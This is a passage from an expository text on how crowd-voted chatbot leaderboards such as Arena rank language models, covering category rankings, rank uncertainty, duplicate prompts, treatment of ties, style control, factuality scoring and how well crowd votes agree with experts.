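Filtering leaves the mix of prompts roughly as users made it. Arena's categories instead split the votes, and each part gets its own leaderboard. One of the most widely used categories covers hard prompts. LMSYS checked each prompt against seven criteria, such as whether it asks for a specific output or needs knowledge of a particular field (*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Among English prompts, Claude 3 Opus ranked below Llama-3-70B-Instruct overall but above it on hard prompts.

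By November 2025 the Hard category included about a third of all prompts. Arena then added a stricter category, Expert, which selects 5.5% of prompts for their depth of reasoning and specificity. "Expert" describes the prompt, and the person who wrote it may not be qualified to judge the answer. On the same day Arena introduced eight occupational leaderboards, including ones for software, law and government, medicine, and writing.

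Arena's *Studying the Frontier* (2025) compares the general and Expert scores of 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025. On general prompts, Grok 4.1 scored 1465 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460, so Grok's expected win rate against Opus under the Elo formula was 51%. On Expert prompts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok scored 1440, so Opus's expected win rate was 65%.

That pair is an extreme case. The median model that reasons at length before answering gained 15 points on Expert prompts, while the median model that doesn't lost 9. Both groups had exceptions, and Opus 4.5 itself gained more without the extra reasoning (85 points) than with it (52).

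Ratings in a narrow category are less precise because they are based on fewer votes. A model with 10,000 votes would have only about 550 on Expert prompts, and the uncertainty in a comparison with an equally strong model would grow from about ±7 points to about ±29. The 105-point gap between Opus and Grok is far larger than that, but distinguishing models 10 points apart on an Expert leaderboard would take many more votes.

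### How much the order changes

Rankings will change somewhat between categories because each category has fewer votes and more noise. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) tried to measure how much of the change is real. They took a public set of about 140,000 Arena comparisons, left out ties, and kept ten well-known models. Each prompt is tagged from a list of ten tags, such as code, math, creativity and specificity. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, a model has a base strength plus an adjustment for each tag on the prompt.

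They then calculated a 95% range for each model's rank, based on the gaps between its rating and those of the other nine. If two of the others are clearly better and three are clearly worse, the model's rank is between 3 and 7. The table shows the estimated rank and its range for four of the models, on prompts with a single tag.

| Model | Code | Creativity | Problem solving | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
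| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (1–8) | 3 (2–9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 7 (2–9) | 4 (1–8) | 5 (2–9) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 9 (6–10) | 1 (1) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 2 (1–8) | 10 (6–10) |

The estimated ranks vary a lot between tags, but most of the ranges are wide. Across the ten models and ten tags, the average range covers nearly seven of the ten possible ranks, and only two of the 100 ranges contain a single rank. Grok-4 and Qwen-Max are the only models with two tags whose ranges do not overlap. For each of the other eight models, the data are compatible with the same rank on every kind of prompt.

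Prompts with a single tag are also somewhat artificial, since real ones usually have several. Avelar Menendez and colleagues therefore tried two realistic combinations. On complex coding prompts, Qwen-Max came second (possible ranks 1 to 3) and Grok-4 came last, with no other rank possible. On creative prompts, Grok-4 came first, again with no other rank possible, and Qwen-Max came ninth (possible ranks 4 to 10). An overall ranking therefore hides that a few models specialize.

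The same researchers looked at prompt length in an older set of about 55,000 comparisons. GPT-4-1106 was clearly the best of five models on prompts of up to 240 tokens (words or pieces of words). Beyond 1,127 tokens, any of the five could have held any rank. The data may have included too few long prompts to reveal differences between the models.

Jung and colleagues used much finer categories. They had a language model describe each prompt's topic, grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters, and sorted the clusters into 53 categories. They then ranked the models by win rate within each category and measured how well that ranking correlated with the overall one, where 1 means the same order. Three categories, including home maintenance and server administration, had correlations above 0.93. The correlation was 0.70 for web design and 0.60 for data processing.

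Three of Anthropic's Claude models ranked in the top five for data processing, though none of the company's eight models made the overall top 20. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in math, where it won 138 battles and lost 30. That record is hard to attribute to luck, but many of the smaller shifts in rank could be, since an average category has about 2,600 votes, or fewer than 100 battles per model.

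Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that the overall ranking hides disagreement between groups of voters, above all between languages. They analysed 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages, and report that 72% of these votes cancel out because each is matched by an opposite vote on the same pair of models.

This figure is weaker evidence that voters disagree than it seems. A model that leads another by 100 points wins 64 battles in 100, and its 36 losses cancel 36 of its wins, so 72% of the votes cancel out. This can happen even if every voter has the same tastes and the better model gives the worse answer about a third of the time.

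Moondra and colleagues also fitted 388 separate rankings to groups of votes that shared a language, a language family, a type of task, or a combination of these. The rankings by language had much wider gaps between models than the overall ranking and predicted the votes in their own groups better. Grok-4, one of the overall top five, came last among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

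But some groups had as few as 50 votes, about two battles per model, and a fit to so little data produces wide gaps by chance. The researchers also tested each ranking on the same votes they had fitted it to, which makes any ranking look better than it is. Random groups of votes showed narrower gaps than the language groups, so language probably matters to some extent, but measuring how much would require a test on new votes.

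The paper reports that five rankings together "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five gave the actual winner a high enough chance of winning. This standard is easy to meet, because two rankings would cover every vote, whatever the voters thought, if one had wide gaps between models and the other was its exact reverse.

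### Repeated prompts

Even if every category is fair, a rating can be skewed when one prompt appears many times in slightly different forms. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examined this problem using 17 models and Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts chosen because they separate strong models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, the model had dropped well down the Elo ranking.

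A model that wins 60% of battles on 500 prompts has 300 wins. If 250 duplicate prompts are added and the model loses on all of them, its win rate falls to 300 in 750, or 40%, even though the model has not changed and the duplicates contain no new information about it.

Liu and colleagues propose ratings that don't change when copies are added. They treat the evaluation as a game in which one player chooses a model, another chooses a challenger to beat it, and a third chooses a prompt and scores when the prompt separates the two models. Each player may mix several choices, and the game is in equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only their own mix. A model's rating is its performance against the prompts and challengers in that equilibrium.

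A copied prompt gives the first player no new option, so the original and its copies share the weight the original would have had alone. A standard rule for choosing among the many possible equilibria still let the copies affect the result, so the researchers had to design a special one. With their rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even with 500 copies added. Since it was also the judge, this does not show that it was the best of the 17. Without any copies, the new ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places.

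However, there is a good argument for letting repeated prompts count. If a thousand people ask for help with a cover letter, a ranking meant to reflect what people want should give that need more weight than a riddle one person asked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory. An equilibrium rating also no longer predicts how often typical users will prefer a model, because it emphasizes prompts that separate strong models rather than those people ask most. Arena's cap on frequent prompts is a compromise between counting every repeat and ignoring repeats.

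The method would also be hard to use on a live site. It needs a verdict for every pair of models on every prompt, and this experiment used a language model to produce over half a million of them. On Arena, a prompt usually gets one battle and one vote.

The same paper simulates what might happen if developers kept trying to raise their Elo ratings. Each simulated model has a level in each of several skills, and each prompt tests a mix of skills. In every round the researchers added a new model, chosen to have the highest possible rating. Over 32 trials, the models became increasingly specialized in the skills that were most common among the prompts, since improving those raises the average fastest. They specialized even more when the simulation also added whichever prompt best separated the current models. Real developers have other goals besides their ratings, so the simulation shows a pressure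 that a prompt mix can create but doesn't predict how models will develop.

### Saving votes by choosing prompts

Human votes cost money, and researchers learn very little from a vote between two nearly identical answers, so prompts that separate the models are useful. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, tried to identify these prompts before anyone voted. They generated both models' answers, compared the probabilities that each model had assigned to its own words, and showed people the most dissimilar pairs first.

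For two sizes of the Flan-T5 model, this ordering cut the number of ties in the first 20% of prompts by 54% compared with a random order. For two sizes of Dolly, the best version of the method cut ties by 22%. The method helped less with models from different families, which produce fewer ties to begin with. For a Flan-T5 model against a Dolly model, one of the two measures of dissimilarity reduced ties by about 10% and the other increased them slightly.

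The selected prompts also gave a stable Elo order sooner. With the votes in random order, the model that ranked lower after all the votes was ahead at the 30% mark in both the Flan-T5 pair and the Dolly pair. With the selected prompts, the model that ranked higher after all the votes was ahead from early on. The two Dolly models finished less than 6 points apart, so agreement with their final order is not strong evidence.

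Selecting prompts in this way can exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose models A and B give equally good answers to 80 prompts out of 100, and A wins 15 of the other 20. If voters see only those 20, A wins 75% and leads by 191 points. If they see all 100 and each tie counts as half a win, A scores 55% and leads by 35 points. A ranks higher in both cases, but a user would get a very different impression of how much the choice between the models matters.

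The models' order could also change if one model does better on prompts that produce dissimilar answers. Boubdir and colleagues warn that their method may overrepresent some challenges and underrepresent areas where models behave alike. They recommend using it to decide which prompts to judge first on a limited budget, not which to leave out.

### One ranking or many

A single ranking is the most precise one available because it uses every vote. It suits people who ask chatbots about many different things, provided that their mix of prompts resembles that of Arena's users. It often gives a fair idea of how models rank within categories too. In the study by Avelar Menendez and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ranked in the top five for all ten tags. A single ranking also makes it harder for companies to pick only the results that favor their models. With dozens of categories, many models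 can rank first in at least one, and a few of those first places will be due to chance.

The average rating across all prompts can mislead someone with a particular use in mind. In mid-2025, a company choosing a model to clean up spreadsheets by overall ranking would have passed over the Claude models, although three of them were in the top five for data processing. Arena's own service, Max, sends each prompt to the model predicted to handle it best, which is useful only if different models are best for different prompts.

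Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets readers choose the categories that matter to them, weight each one, and see how the ranking changes. They can also open the prompts in a category to check that they match its name. In the earlier example, a reader who writes code half the time would set the coding share to 50%, and A would lead B by 35 points. But changing the weights does not add any votes, so a ranking built from a few small categories is as uncertain as the rankings within those categories.

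When a category has few votes, votes from related categories can help to rank its models. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, arrange the ratings in a table with a row for each type of task and a column for each model, and assume that a few underlying abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions, explain most of the ratings. If models that do well in math also tend to do well in coding, votes on math prompts help to estimate the coding ranking. For each category, the method sorts the models into those clearly among the top few, those clearly not, and those with too few votes to tell. On Arena data with ten categories and thirty models, it identified the top models in each category more accurately than fitting each category separately when votes were scarce. It would work less well for a category that has little in common with the others.

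## Deciding what counts as a win

Two answers can differ in several ways, and a vote reduces them to one result. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. Model A replies "About 70 °C", which is right. Model B writes four paragraphs with headings and a bulleted list. It correctly explains that air pressure falls with altitude and that water therefore boils at a lower temperature, but it gives that temperature as 85 °C, which is wrong. The winner depends on how much weight the judge gives to the correct temperature, the explanation and the formatting.

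| Criterion | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Preference (which answer the user would rather have) | B, unless the user knows or checks the figure |
| Correctness | A |
| Helpfulness (which answer serves the user's purpose) | A for a climber planning meals, perhaps B for a student curious about altitude |
| Safety | Tie |
| Presentation | B |

If the question were about the safe dose of a painkiller, a similar error would make B lose on safety too.

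Arena counts the response a voter prefers as the winner and lets the voter decide what makes it better. In *How It Works*, Arena tells users to decide which answer "best fits your needs", and in its instructions for battle mode, updated in November 2026, it simply asks which response they prefer. Anthropic was more specific in its 2021 study and told contractors to choose the more helpful and honest reply.

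One advantage of an open criterion is that the person who wrote the prompt usually knows best what the answer is for. Another, raised in a talk about Arena's data at the AI Engineer conference (2026), is that preference has no fixed ceiling. Once models can answer every question on a test, the test no longer separates them, but users can still find one answer better than another.

However, voters can reward correctness only when they notice it. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and Arena acknowledges that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect accuracy. If many users voted for B in the Everest example, their votes would count in the Bradley–Terry fit as evidence that B is the stronger model, and more votes of the same kind would only make the fit more certain.

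### Ties and the half-win rule

Voters who see no difference, or can't decide between a correct answer and a well-presented one, can choose a tie. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side, so in online Elo the actual score S is 0.5. A model rated 1100 has an expected score of 0.64 against one rated 1000, so with K = 32 a tie lowers its rating by 4.5 points and raises the weaker model's by the same amount. In a Bradley–Terry fit, half of the ties count as wins for one model and half as wins for the other.

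Counting a tie as half a win for each model narrows the gap between their ratings. If A beats B 60 times and loses 40 times, A leads by about 70 Elo points. Adding 50 ties gives A 85 wins and B 65, which reduces A's lead to about 47 points, even though A still wins 60% of the battles that have a winner.

The half-win rule would shrink all the gaps and leave the order much the same if every pair of models tied equally often, but it can change the order if some models tie more than others. Suppose A and C each play 100 battles against the same opponent. A wins 60, loses 40 and never ties, while C wins 33, loses 17 and ties 50. Under the half-win rule, A leads the opponent by 70 points and C leads it by 56, so A, which wins more often overall, ranks higher. If the fit leaves out ties, C leads the opponent by 115 points and ranks above A, because C wins more often when voters have a preference.

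### When both answers are bad

A "both are bad" vote, like a tie, has no winner, but it also shows that the voter found both answers unacceptable. Arena's early code, quoted by a user in the forum thread *Human level representation?*, ignored this difference and scored both kinds of vote as 0.5. Two models that both failed therefore moved closer in the ratings, just as if both had done well.

Arena still records ties and "both bad" votes separately. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 with four possible results: a win for either model, a tie, or "both_bad". The example code in LMArena's announcement of its ranking package includes all four in the Bradley–Terry fit. The announcement does not give the value assigned to "both_bad", but it is most likely half a win for each model, because Bradley–Terry does not allow both sides to lose. Arena also creates battles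 from ordinary chats. It discards these battles if the user skips the vote, so every vote it counts from this source has a winner.

In the 2025 version of the site, the vote also affected the next battle in the same conversation. After a win, both new models received the winning answer as context. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model received the previous answer from its own side of the screen, so one might have to continue from a worse answer than the other.

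Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database built from the same release, instead gives 0.5 for a tie but 0 for "both are bad", the same as for a loss. This preserves the information that both answers were poor. In online Elo, though, both models would lose points, so each such vote would lower the pool's average rating.

The user who quoted Arena's code also suggested counting "both are bad" as a win for human intelligence against both models. This imaginary competitor would fit into the Bradley–Terry model, and its rating would measure how good an answer has to be before voters accept it. It would need some losses, for instance whenever a voter picks a winner, because a competitor that wins every battle has no best finite rating. The imaginary competitor's rating would probably have risen between 2023 and 2024, because Arena's voters grew harsher.

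Some leaderboards don't offer a "both bad" option. In *Add "both bad" option*, ChuckMcSneed asked for one on Judge Arena, where users compare models that grade other models' answers. Another user complained that they couldn't penalize both models when both gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to something that deserved a 2. A representative of Atla, the company behind the site, replied that A, B and tie already cover every case without overlap, and that adding "both bad" would lead to requests for "both good" and "both mediocre". Those three options are enough to rank the models, but not to tell whether the top model is any good.

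### What a tie says about the models

The half-win rule treats a tie as evidence that two models are equally strong. Raphael Tang and colleagues question this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025). They suspected that ties depend more on the prompt, because both models will probably get a very easy question right even if one is stronger.

The researchers tested the idea on three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 battles among 55 text models, 24,000 among 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 among 17 models that can read images. Ties made up 30–40% of each set. They went through the battles in order with four rating systems (Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and an online form of Bradley–Terry), predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a tie when the two models' chances of winning were close enough. They then repeated the run without updating the ratings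 after ties, but still counted ties when scoring the predictions.

Skipping rating updates after ties improved accuracy by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so fewer updates alone do not explain the gain. The researchers also set the cutoff for predicting a tie using the version that updated on ties, which should have favored that version.

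These are relative gains, and the absolute ones are small. On the search data, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Always predicting a tie would be right 30–40% of the time, so the ratings were not very good at predicting individual battles with or without tie updates. Still, discarding a third of the votes did not make the predictions worse, which would be surprising if each tie were good evidence that two models were equal.

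The study is weaker evidence about Arena's own ranking. All four systems update ratings one battle at a time, so a tie adds noise that a fit to all votes at once would average out. Elo, which doesn't track how uncertain each rating is, gained the most. The study also measured predictions and did not test whether any model would change rank.

To find out when ties occur, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts in 3,000 battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely for prompts with a difficulty of 0 as for other prompts, and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective prompts. If 35% of other battles ended in ties, about 48% of those with the easiest prompts would. The most subjective prompts produced somewhat fewer ties than average, and scores in between made no clear difference. Difficulty therefore explains some ties but probably not most.

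Arena's voters usually pick a winner even when the prompt is as easy as a greeting, perhaps because there is no single correct reply to "hi". The study of draws doesn't separate "both are bad" votes from ordinary ties. If its data included both, the effect of difficulty may have partly canceled out, since two models are more likely to fail together on hard prompts.

### Giving ties their own probability

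Instead of splitting ties or discarding them, a model can predict how often they happen. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that a judge calls a tie whenever the perceived difference between two competitors falls below a threshold. With strengths π_A and π_B, the chances of a win are:

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + νπ_B)

P(B wins) = π_B / (νπ_A + π_B)

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The parameter ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. When ν equals 1, there are no ties and the formulas reduce to the Bradley–Terry model.

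Davidson's model, from 1970, gives ties a share of their own in the denominator:

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

Here ν sets how common ties are, and ties never happen when ν is 0. For any ν, the odds of an A win against a B win are π_A to π_B.

The choice of model affects the size of the gap. For the earlier example of 60 wins, 40 losses and 50 ties, the four methods give:

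| Treatment of ties | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| Half a win each | 47 points |
| Rao–Kupper | 53 points |
| Davidson | 70 points |
| Left out | 70 points |

Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's model both assume that ties become rarer as the gap between two competitors grows. The data in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* hardly show this. The chance of a tie was about the same for most gaps and only 4–11% below average for the widest tenth. This may still be consistent with Davidson's model. If equally strong language models tie in a third of their battles, it predicts ties in 32% of battles at a gap of 100 points and 30% at 200 points, a drop of about a tenth. Rao and Kupper's model predicts a steeper fall, to 25% at 200 points. A tie may therefore be evidence about the gap between two language models, but much weaker evidence than the half-win rule implies.

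In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues fitted both models to 1,374,996 Arena battles among 129 language models. About 20% of the battles were ties, and the errors in predicting them exceeded 10% because a single ν applies to every pair, while some pairs tie more often than others with the same rating gap. For example, two models that write in nearly the same way may tie more often than two with contrasting styles.

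A separate tie parameter for each of the 3,455 pairs that had met would solve this, but it would also fit chance variation in pairs with few votes. The researchers' compromise, which they call a factored tie model, gives each language model a short list of numbers and calculates the tie parameter of a pair from the two lists:

η_AB = g_A · φ_B + g_B · φ_A

Here η is the logarithm of ν. The lists g come from the votes, and the lists φ are fixed in advance. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Longer lists let the model represent more detailed patterns of ties.

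This reduced the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude and also improved the fit to wins and losses. A close fit is not surprising, since the version Ameli and colleagues highlight has lists of 20 numbers, and so 2,580 tie parameters for 3,455 pairs. The effect on the ranking was smaller. Across 12 versions of their framework, the top models' positions were stable, while lower-ranked models moved more. Most of the differences came from whether a version allowed for correlations between models' performances, and the treatment of ties mattered less.

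### Style control

In the Everest example, the voter picks a winner but may do so for its looks, and better handling of ties would not help with that. This problem made Arena's ranking look odd to many people in 2024, when GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* set out to measure how much of a model's score came from the length and formatting of its answers.

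The method, called style control, adds terms to the Bradley–Terry fit, as Arena now also does to correct for the position of the answers. In the ordinary fit, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is the difference between their strengths, β_A − β_B. With style control, it becomes:

log-odds = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how the two answers in a battle differ on one feature: length in tokens, or the number of headers, bold passages or lists. Each γ is the effect of that feature on the vote, which is the same for all models. The leaderboard ranks the models by strength alone.

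For length, z starts from this ratio:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A 20-token difference becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then normalized the features so their effects could be compared.

Length mattered by far the most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival gets a 43-point Elo advantage, which raises an even chance of winning to 56%. A one-unit difference in any of the formatting features gives an advantage of 3 to 5 points. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long.

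Suppose a wordy model leads a terse one by 70 points in the ordinary fit, and its answers are typically longer by one unit. Style control would attribute 43 of those points to length and leave a lead of 27, so the wordy model should win 54% of battles between equally long answers. The fit can separate the two effects because the difference in length varies from battle to battle, even between the same two models. If each model's answers never varied in length, the fit could hardly separate them.

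The table shows how six models moved in the overall ranking in 2024. Several models share sixth place in the ordinary fit because Arena gives models the same rank when the votes do not show a clear difference between them.

| Model | Ordinary fit | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
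| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a shared first place, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. The results support the suspicion that style had raised the small models' rankings, though ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first in every version.

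LMSYS warned that its analysis is observational. Working through a reasoning problem step by step, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. The coefficient for length then includes some of the value of the reasoning, so style control underrates models that give thorough answers. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

The four features also leave out tone. If voters like friendly answers, a friendly model keeps the points that it wins this way. (Arena lists a separate analysis that controls for sentiment.)

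Style control was optional in 2024 and the default by August 2025. Arena has logged all changes to its method since July 2025, and this one is not in the log, so the switch probably came before then. According to the benchmark tracker LLM Reference, style control was still the default for the text leaderboard on 28 October 2026, so the headline scores of current models such as Gemini 4 Carbon include the adjustment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also describes style control for a competing leaderboard.

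Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard, which ranks models that look things up on the web. On 26 August 2025, less than three weeks after that leaderboard opened, Arena returned it to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. It had noticed that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and wanted to study the effects before adjusting for them. The difference may arise because a longer search answer often contains more of what the user was looking for. For ordinary chat, Arena found the style coefficients fairly stable over time.

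### Formatting as part of quality

One objection to style control is that good formatting makes an answer better. A recipe is easier to follow as a numbered list, and a comparison of five phones is easier to read with headings. If users prefer formatted answers for reasons like these, removing the effect of formatting makes the ranking a worse guide to what they want.

LMSYS answered that the method lets readers see the effects of style and content separately. The ordinary ranking shows which model's answers people prefer as written, and the controlled ranking estimates which they would prefer if length and formatting were equal. The controlled ranking is more useful to a company that will set its own format, such as two-sentence replies, while the ordinary one may be better for someone who will read the answers as they come. But most readers look only at the default ranking, so Arena's choice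 of default matters.

By 2026 Arena had largely accepted the objection. It wrote that rewarding style is not wrong, because communicating well is essential in chat, and that the deeper worry is that a polished answer can hide errors. Style control addresses this worry only indirectly, by reducing the reward for polish whether or not the answer is accurate. In the Everest example, B would get less credit for its win because its answer is long and well formatted, and the reduction would be the same if B had given the right temperature.

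On 14 July 2026, Arena launched an optional ranking that measures errors directly. It takes a random sample of battles and extracts the claims in each answer that can be checked on the web. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average wins. Each result is a number between 0 and 1, not just a win or loss, so a wider margin counts for more.

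If neither answer contains a checkable claim, the battle doesn't count toward factuality. If only one does, that answer ties when its claims are mostly true and loses when they are mostly false. A model therefore never loses on factuality for making no claims.

The fit then finds the ratings that best match the votes and the factuality results, weighted 75% and 25%. Suppose a model wins 40% of the votes against an opponent but scores 60% on factuality. On votes alone, it would trail by 70 points. With factuality included, the weighted average is 45%, so it trails by 35 points.

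Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. In the text battles, 87% of the claims were true. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more likely to be accurate. As Arena gave factuality more weight, OpenAI's GPT models and Grok models rose or held steady, while Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply.

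An average over claims is still a crude measure of correctness. If B makes ten claims about Everest and only the temperature is wrong, its average is about 0.9 against A's 1.0. A wins only narrowly, even though B was wrong about the one thing the user asked. If B had left out the temperature and only explained air pressure, both answers would average about 1.0 and tie.

Arena relies on the votes to penalize such answers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that a weight of 100% would favor models that say very little, since the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make no claims. It also says that the checking is more pedantic than most people would be, and that a long answer that is 90% true may be more useful than a very short one that is entirely true.

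### Separate ratings for separate criteria

The weights in a blended score can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model X leads model Y by 30 points on preference and trails by 60 on factuality. X leads overall by about 8 points if factuality gets 25% of the weight, but trails by about 15 if it gets 50%. Collecting more votes can't determine the right weight, because users such as novelists and pharmacists need different things from a model.

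The alternative is to publish a rating for each criterion. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* credits this idea to Wu and Aji (2025), who found in *Style over substance* that a single Elo score gives too much weight to fluent writing and too little to factual correctness. They proposed a Multi-Elo Rating System. In such a system, the judge might decide separately which answer is more accurate, more helpful and better written, and each set of verdicts would produce its own ratings. The Everest battle would then count as a win for A on accuracy and a win for B on writing.

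Separate ratings take more work, since judges have to make several decisions per battle, and they don't make judges any better at spotting errors. A user who doesn't know the boiling point of water on Everest may well mark B as more accurate because it sounds more knowledgeable, and the accuracy rating would then contain the very mistake it was meant to reveal. Separate ratings therefore work best when each criterion has a suitable judge, such as a fact-checker for accuracy and the user for helpfulness.

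Arena collects both kinds of verdict, and its blog post on factuality shows how each model's score changes as the weight moves from 0 to 100%. As of July 2026, readers could turn the factuality adjustment on or off on the leaderboard but could not change its 25% weight.

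## People as judges

On Arena, the person who wrote the prompt normally decides which of the two answers wins. Members of the site's Discord community could once vote on videos made from other people's prompts, but by March 2026 Arena had limited those votes to the prompt's author too.

### Who votes

Arena describes its voters as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but does not say how large each group is. Each person can cast as many votes as they like. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. The audience has grown a great deal since then. According to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*, the company reported more than 10 million monthly visitors and 82 million total votes in June 2026. The text leaderboard used only 9.2 million votes in November, so the total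 presumably includes votes on images, video and code, as well as votes that don't count toward any ranking.

The most detailed information about individual voters, now more than two years old, comes from a log of votes that LMSYS released in August 2024. The log gives each voter a code derived from their network address. Chen and colleagues found 491,867 codes in 1.8 million battles, an average of fewer than four battles each. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on models with fixed versions, and the 6% whose votes spanned at least a month cast 29%.

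Frequent voters were also slightly harsher. In the same month, a vote from someone with at least ten earlier votes was 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". These figures are approximate because a code doesn't always correspond to one person. Everyone in an office may share a network address, and one person may vote from both a laptop and a phone.

Researchers know less about recent voters. Moondra and colleagues used Arena votes from 2025 and note that their data do not identify voters, so one person may have cast many of the votes. Arena removes personal information before it shares data, and its FAQ lists only prompts, results and model pairings as available to researchers. This protects voters' privacy, but outsiders can't tell how many people contributed to the current ranking, how often each of them votes, or whether the person who judged a medical answer had any medical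 training.

### Agreement with experts

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. They asked experts (graduate students at UC Berkeley) to judge the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The experts checked facts with a search engine and usually spent three to five minutes on each battle.

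The table shows how often the judges agreed. The last column gives the agreement expected if each judge had picked GPT-4-Turbo just as often but without reading the answers, assuming the judges always chose a winner.

| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
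| Llama-2-13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues call the agreement between the crowd and the experts high and conclude that the crowd's votes are of decent quality. The crowd agrees with the experts about as often as the experts agree with each other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports similar agreement, about 80%, both among human experts and between people and GPT-4 as a judge.

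These rates are less impressive when compared with chance, because GPT-4-Turbo was so much stronger than its opponents that judges would often have agreed even if they had ignored the answers. In the battles against Llama-2-13B, the crowd agreed with the experts barely more often than chance would predict. The chance figures would be somewhat lower if some verdicts were ties, and with so few battles each agreement rate is uncertain by about 7 percentage points or more. The study is therefore weak evidence that individual votes are accurate.

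The comparison with experts is better evidence that the crowd ranks models correctly when the gap between them is large. The crowd and both experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to each opponent, but the crowd preferred it less strongly. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of battles according to the crowd, and 89% and 87% according to the two experts. Those win rates correspond to a lead of about 250 Elo points for the crowd and 330 to 370 for the experts.

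The researchers found that the experts mostly disagreed with each other on prompts with no single right answer, where either response could be called better. Most of the additional disagreement between the crowd and the experts came from voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This additional disagreement is not a matter of taste, and it would probably be larger for questions that require specialist knowledge, which the graduate students may also have lacked.

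### Carelessness or taste

A prompt on Arena usually gets one vote, so the data rarely show whether two people would choose the same answer, but they do show how often voters choose the higher-rated model. In the log that Chen and colleagues studied, when two models were at least 20 points apart, the higher-rated one received 66.7% of the votes that picked a winner. A weaker model sometimes gives the better answer, so the other third of those votes need not reflect mistakes or unusual tastes.

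Careless voters who pick a side at random narrow the rating gaps between models, but they don't change the order unless their votes affect some models more than others. Suppose model A leads model B by 100 points among careful voters, so it wins 64% of their battles. If one voter in five picks at random, A's win rate falls to 61% and its lead to 79 points.

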